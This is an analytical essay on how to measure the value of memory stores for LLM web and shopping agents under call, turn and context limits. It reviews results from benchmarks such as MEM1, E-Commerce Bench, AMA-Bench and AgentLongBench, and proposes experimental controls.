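When the cap rose from 10 to 30, the plain agent searched 75% more but answered almost no additional questions correctly. Between 30 and 100, its accuracy rose by two points with less than half an extra search per question, so part of that rise may be chance. Liu and colleagues found that the agent often stopped because it thought it had an adequate answer or was stuck. A cap of 100 therefore hardly limits this agent.

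Without any tools, the same model answered 6.3% of the questions. More than half of its score with ten calls may therefore have come from questions that needed no searching, and limiting calls on those questions can't reveal much about memory. The scores are also very low by current standards, and newer agents probably use their calls better.

The last row of the table shows that telling the agent how many calls it had left improved its accuracy as much as raising the cap tenfold. If a memory module also keeps a count of calls, the agent may do better because it can plan its budget, not because it remembers pages. Anyone testing memory should therefore show the count to every version of the agent or to none.

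Liu and colleagues also compared the plain agent with SLIM, an agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary. On BrowseComp, SLIM was about one point ahead with two models and one point behind with the third. On HLE-Search, a set of 200 questions chosen because they require searching, SLIM was six points behind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both agents were allowed up to 100 calls per tool, but the plain agent used only about 14 searches per BrowseComp question, so this comparison covers the loose-budget row of the two-by-two table. Filling the tight-budget row would require running the same two agents with perhaps five or ten calls.

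### Turn limits in MEM1

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to carry forward its own running summary while the software deletes most of its earlier history. Because such a model can lose track of how long it has been working, they added a line to each new result with the number of turns left, to help the agent decide when to stop. To keep runs from becoming too long, their question-answering tests allowed 6 turns for sets of up to four questions and 20 for larger sets.

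They also tested shopping on WebShop, where the score includes partial credit:

| Agent | Score (out of 100) | Largest prompt, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full history | 25.5 | 5,300 |
| GPT-4o, MEM1's procedure without its training | 13.8 | 990 |
| The same, with the memory system A-MEM | 24.5 | 1,840 |
| AgentLM-13B | 70.8 | 2,360 |
| MEM1, trained on WebShop | 70.9 | 810 |

GPT-4o lost about 12 points when it had to rely on its own summary, and A-MEM restored nearly 11 of them. This is reasonable evidence that stored history can replace deleted history in a shopping task. The results don't show whether the agent without A-MEM tried to compensate by reopening pages, because they cover only one turn limit and don't count repeat visits.

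MEM1's large lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence for MEM1's kind of memory, since MEM1 had trained on this shop and GPT-4o hadn't. AgentLM-13B, a larger model trained for agent work, scored almost the same as MEM1 using prompts about three times as long. GPT-4o must also have had problems besides memory, because even with its full history it scored well below 45.6, the score for always buying the first result in the original WebShop tests, although the test instructions may have differed.

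The question sets come a little closer to varying the budget, because the 20-turn limit stayed the same when the number of questions doubled from 8 to 16. For an untrained 7-billion-parameter model following MEM1's procedure, A-MEM raised the share of correct answers from 12.1% to 14.1% with 8 questions and from 2.5% to 4.6% with 16. Both gains are about two points, though the gain with 16 questions nearly doubles a very low score. The longer sets also contain more to remember, so even a clearly larger gain wouldn't have shown that the shortage of turns caused it.

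### Running a shop on a 600-minute day

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) limits the agent's memory and makes every lookup take up working time. A language model manages up to four simulated online shops for a year, starting with ¥100,000. It buys stock, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and ships orders. It has 600 working minutes a day, and each tool call uses some of them. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, messaging suppliers takes 30 and opening a shop takes 60. Moving on to the next day takes no time, but the agent loses whatever minutes are left.

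The model has a context window of 128,000 tokens. When its history reaches 120,000, the software deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000. The agent is told this rule and can save up to 20 notes, which the software doesn't delete. Across 90 runs with 18 models, the software deleted exchanges this way 1,495 times.

The two limits interact less than one might expect. Reading the notes takes 10 minutes, the same as looking up a supplier or a list of products, so it saves no time over repeating one of those lookups. It can save 20 minutes when it replaces market research, which takes 30. Once the agent has read a note, the text also takes up room in the context window, and the software may later delete that copy along with everything else.

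The agents also had plenty of time over the year, though some individual days may have been full. GPT-5.5 made the most calls, about 5,100 in each of the three runs in which it completed the year. At roughly 15 minutes per call, estimated from the price list, those calls used about a third of the year's 219,000 working minutes. Most models made far fewer calls.

Only 2.1% of the agents' calls used their notes. Qwen3.5-Plus never used them, while GPT-5.5 used them about 135 times per run. Of the 2,180 product and supplier queries, 746 repeated an earlier query word for word. The repeats occurred in 76 of the 90 runs and took an average of 83 minutes per run, or about 0.04% of the year. Because repeating a query took so little time, an agent had little reason to write the answers down.

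Prices the agent has negotiated are harder to look up again. The warehouse list shows what it paid for goods in the warehouse, but the simulation doesn't otherwise show past deals. Fan, Shen and colleagues examined repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier and measured how far each price was above the best one the agent had already obtained. They then shuffled the prices randomly and measured again. For 16 of the 18 models, the gap was larger in the actual order than in random order, which means these agents tended to pay more as time went on.

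Forgetting or poor bargaining could explain this. The two models that did better than random used their notes about 38 and 13 times per run, fewer times than several models that did worse. Fan, Shen and colleagues also found that most models bargained worse in the second half of a run. They say possible causes include deleted history, little-used notes and the lack of any training during a run, but that their results can't distinguish between them.

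The benchmark was not run without the notes, so its results can't show what the notes contributed. Running it with and without notes, at both the current day length and a much shorter one, would make it a two-by-two experiment. The shorter day would have to be under about 200 minutes to limit even GPT-5.5 on average, and that would also leave less time to try new suppliers.

### Counting second looks

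Counting repeat visits can reveal forgetting even when the agent completes the task. In the invented example, the agents with and without memory scored only 4 points apart under the loose budget. If the agent without memory had also reopened three pages per purchase, while the agent with memory reopened none, the experimenter would know that looking things up again was keeping the scores close.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues count a file read as a repeat if at least 80% of its distinct lines have already appeared in an earlier read. They ignore outputs of fewer than five lines and calculate

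repeat rate = repeated reads / all reads

Dividing by the total number of reads keeps an agent from seeming forgetful just because its run was long. On a website, the experimenter would first have to remove menus and other text that repeats across pages, because two different product pages in the same shop may share most of their lines.

An agent may repeat a step for reasons other than forgetting. It may have to return to a product page to press the "buy" button, or may want to check whether the price has changed. In the simulated shops, an agent can also have a good reason to repeat a supplier search, because each search lists suppliers in a new order and leaves out any that have gone bankrupt. *TIDE*'s measure of actions that repeat in loops detects agents that are stuck, but not an agent that reopens a page once and then buys the right shoes.

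The most useful comparison is between how often an agent rereads information it has lost and how often it rereads information it still has. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues made this comparison and found that agents selectively reread the output that the software had deleted. A web experiment could remove the first pair's page from the history and keep the second pair's page. If the agent reopens the removed page much more often than the kept one, across many tasks with the order of the pairs shuffled, it is probably replacing what it lost.

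## Do results under a small limit hold for agents with large context windows?

With a five-step window, the sneaker-buying agent loses all three prices before it has to choose, but it would keep them all in GPT-5.2's 400,000-token window, which fits about 55 page visits of median length. Critics therefore object that small limits create a problem customers don't have.

Defenders of testing under a small limit mainly reply that some tasks are too long for any window, and that models use long histories unreliably even when those histories fit. They can add that developers often shorten the history themselves, as they did for the WebVoyager agent.

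### Reading the whole record or using a memory system

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 208 records of agent runs, including 31 from WebArena. The others came from programming, databases, games, household tasks and research questions that need tools. Annotators wrote 12 questions about each record, such as which click changed a page's title. A model answered them either by reading the record or by using what a memory system had saved from it.

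Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly when it read the record. All 15 existing retrieval and memory systems did worse. The best, EMem, reached 46.1%, a context saturation gap of −5.7 points. Mem0 scored 21.0%.

Only AMA-Agent, which Zhao and colleagues designed for such records, did better than the record, with 57.2%. It copies commands, numbers and addresses word for word and links each step to the ones it depends on. It can also run code on the original record to answer questions that involve counting, so some of its lead may come from searching that record rather than from what it saved.

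These results favour the critics, but the "full history" was sometimes incomplete. Qwen3-32B has a window of 32,768 tokens, and the software cut the middle out of any record that didn't fit. The web records averaged 34,265 tokens, so many of them must have lost some text. Zhao and colleagues plot the web scores without listing them, and the overall averages may not hold for the web.

Scores for other models reading the same records show how little window size reveals on its own:

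| Model | Window (tokens) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 400,000 | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32,768 | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,048,576 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32,768 | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 1,010,000 | 46.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash could fit the longest record, at 996,826 tokens, but did no better than Qwen3-32B, which had a context window 1/32 the size. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of a larger window, but it does show that a model may accept a long history without using it well.

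Zhao and colleagues also generated records of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The score for reading the record fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's score stayed fairly steady. Qwen3-32B's context window also ends at roughly 32,000 tokens, so the drop is good evidence that missing history lowers the score, but much weaker evidence that the model reads long histories badly.

The ranking was similar when agents had to act. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, an agent with its history in the prompt completed 85% of easy tasks and 18% of very hard ones. With AMA-Agent, the figures were 84% and 22%. Agents using four other memory and retrieval systems completed 50% to 68% of the easy tasks and 5% to 14% of the very hard ones.

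*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer records, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The records come from a puzzle in which an agent identifies a hidden Pokémon from feedback on its earlier guesses. The paper compared Qwen3-30B-A3B on its own with the same model using simple retrieval or one of three memory systems. The model on its own did best at most lengths, although it did slightly better with MemoryOS at 32,000 tokens.

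This puzzle is close to a worst case for selective memory, because any clue may rule out a candidate and each memory system retrieved only five pieces of text per question. An agent comparing sneakers, by contrast, needs just three prices. The comparison on this puzzle is also of little use at the longest lengths, because the open models scored close to zero by a million tokens.

The same benchmark has better evidence that models use long inputs unreliably. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell markedly beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40, but Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at 2 million. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

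Accuracy also varied greatly at the same history length. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of one group of questions correctly and 25.3% of another. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap to how much text the model has to go through to gather the evidence, about 540 tokens for the first group and 11,400 for the second. The questions in the two groups also differed in what they asked for, so the amount of text may not fully explain the gap.

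A good score on a long history can also come partly from what the model learned about the subject in training. On questions that required combining clues to find the hidden Pokémon, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on the shorter records. When the researchers replaced every name and attribute with a code such as "Item_84", nearly all the models' scores fell to almost zero.

### When a short record beats the full log

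In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) measured how long a history has to be before a compact record works better. Their test uses a log in which services can gain, lose and regain permission to write to databases. Permissions can expire, and a senior source can overrule a junior one. At the end, a model has to decide whether a given service may write to a given database.

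Each log is paired with another that differs only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, and this difference reverses the correct answer. For example, a service might lose its permission and then regain it in one log, but regain it and then lose it in the other. A model that always refuses, or that uses only which events occurred, gets half the answers right.

The model received either the full log or a short list of the permissions and other conditions currently in force. To build the list, a language model converted each line of the log into a standard format, and ordinary code applied the rules.

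| Model | Events in log | Full log | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95% | about 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

Guo and Guo define a model's operational horizon as

shortest log for which (accuracy with current state − accuracy with full log) ≥ a margin fixed in advance

For gpt-oss-120b, the lead was 4 points at 256 events, which was below the margin, and 7 points at 512. At 1,024 events it was 12 points, or 9 in a second run, so the model's horizon is about 1,024 events. Weaker models reached their horizons at fewer events.

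A log of 256 events takes about 7,000 tokens, so 1,024 events would take roughly 28,000, which is less than four web page visits of median length. The list of current permissions needed about a twentieth as many tokens as the log. A compact record can therefore be useful long before a history fills a large context window.

The number doesn't transfer directly to shopping. Most of the loss came from events about other services and from the length of the log, while extra changes to the service in question made little difference. Web pages also contain a lot of irrelevant text, but a new page seldom cancels information from an earlier one. The horizon for comparing sneakers could be shorter or longer.

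The advantage also depends on how the record is made. When Qwen2.5-14B had to keep its own ledger, rewriting it every 16 events, it did no better than chance after 256 events. Only 8 of 80 final ledgers mentioned the service in question, although a third of the space was unused. The model could read the events, since it had converted 35,743 of 35,744 individual lines correctly, but it dropped facts when it rewrote the ledger.

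Compression wasn't essential either. At 256 events, a system that kept the whole log and selected the relevant lines after seeing the question did as well as the compact record. Performance depended on choosing the facts that determined the answer.

### Choosing and resetting the limit

For an experimenter, the first lesson is to count the facts a store has to hold as well as its tokens. Suppose a full store has room for C notes and deletes one at random whenever it needs space. The chance that a particular note survives N deletions is

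(1 − 1/C)^N

If the sneaker-buying agent saves the first price and its memory store then deletes ten notes, the price is still there about 11% of the time when the store holds five notes and 60% when it holds twenty. If the store can hold every fact it has to keep at once, it deletes nothing, and raising the limit further can't improve its recall. A useful experiment tests limits below and above that size.

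The best limit also depends on how often facts change. Guo and Guo prove a result for memories that choose log lines without regard to their order, for example by keyword. If a permission has switched back and forth m times and the memory keeps b lines, its average error on a pair of twin logs is at least

1/2 − b / (m − 1)

When a memory keeps two lines, the minimum error is 25% after nine changes and 45% after 41, which is close to guessing. A memory that keeps the last change in force needs only one line for that permission. So an experimenter who tests only one limit and one number of changes could reject a method that would work well with others.

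The limit also has to change with the model. On the full log, the reasoning model QwQ-32B fell from 85% at 256 events to 52% at 1,024, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 95% to 87%. One model may therefore need a store for a history that another can read without one. Newer agents may also finish a purchase in fewer steps, which shortens the recall distances and leaves the prices inside a window that used to exclude them.

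For each new model, the experimenter can first run the agent without a store on histories of increasing length to find where its performance begins to fall. That length is a sensible centre for the range of limits to test. An old limit is still useful for comparing two stores under identical conditions, but the results apply less and less to agents in use.

### How often web agents fail for lack of memory

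A model that struggles with long histories may have other, more serious problems. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* takes WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini could complete and makes them longer, for example by joining several into one request. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 185 of 767 web runs, or 24.1%. A language model then sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure on web tasks | Share of failures |
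|---|---|
| Planning error | 74.9% |
| Website problem or unnoticed change | 11.3% |
| Memory limitation | 6.2% |
| Other causes | 7.6% |

"Memory limitation" means the agent had lost information or never retrieved it. It accounted for 10.6% of the GPT model's failures and 2.0% of Claude's. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* separately counts cases in which the agent ignored an instruction that was still in the context window. The table includes these under "other causes", so the two kinds of forgetting together made up less than 14% of web failures.

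The 6.2% is about 36 runs. If perfect memory had made all of them succeed and changed nothing else, the success rate would have risen from 24.1% to about 28.8%. Most of these agents' failures seem to have had little to do with missing history, which is the strongest evidence for the critics.

The labels are uncertain, however. The researchers checked the automatic judge against a human on only 40 runs across all four kinds of task, and planning and memory are hard to separate. In one example, an agent read that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, left to browse video games instead of reporting the total, and ran out of steps. The paper classifies this as accumulated errors, although its totals show no web failures in that category. Someone else might have labelled it poor planning or forgetting.

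The paper's most prominent figure is also unreliable. It reports that 27.5% of failures across all four kinds of task came from memory limits, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. But the shares for the two models are 20.8% and 6.6%, and the combined share must lie between them. Weighted by the number of failures, it is about 15%.

How often memory fails also depends on the task. Finding a cancelled order's total and then a pending order's total is a long task, but the agent doesn't need the first number to find the second. Comparing products across several shops would probably produce more memory failures. On operating-system tasks, which involve long series of commands, memory limitations caused 15.1% of failures.

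### Under the limit and in use

The disagreement is easier to settle if researchers separate two claims. One is that memory matters under a particular limit. The other is that it matters in use, with the history the agent would normally have and the tasks people give it. For a limit K, let

G(K) = success rate with the store − success rate without it

where both agents have the same limit. A positive G(K), with the controls described earlier, supports the first claim. The second claim requires a positive gain when K is the agent's normal history.

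Testing several limits with several models shows how far apart the two claims are. Here are some invented gains from adding the same store to two agents:

| Limit on history | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 20 points | 18 points |
| 20,000 tokens | 12 points | 3 points |
| 80,000 tokens | 6 points | 0 points |
| Normal history | 5 points | 0 points |

At a 5,000-token limit, the store appears about equally valuable to both agents, but with their normal histories, only the older model benefits. An experimenter who tested only the smallest limit would correctly conclude that both agents can use the store, but would be wrong to recommend it to someone buying the newer model. The tool-use tests partly address this problem by using limits from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, and their average gain was smallest at the largest limit.

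The last row resolves the objection about window size but not the one about tasks. If every benchmark task requires comparing several prices, the measured gain may be much larger than a customer would see. Suppose 10% of customers' requests require such comparisons, and the memory store raises success on those by 30 points but makes no difference to the rest. The overall gain is then 3 points.

The store could still be useful even if the last row shows a zero, because the newer agent might reach the same success rate with a 5,000-token history and a store as with its full history, and cost less to run. To find out, the experimenter would have to compare the agents across rows as well as within them, and count the tokens used to build and read the store.
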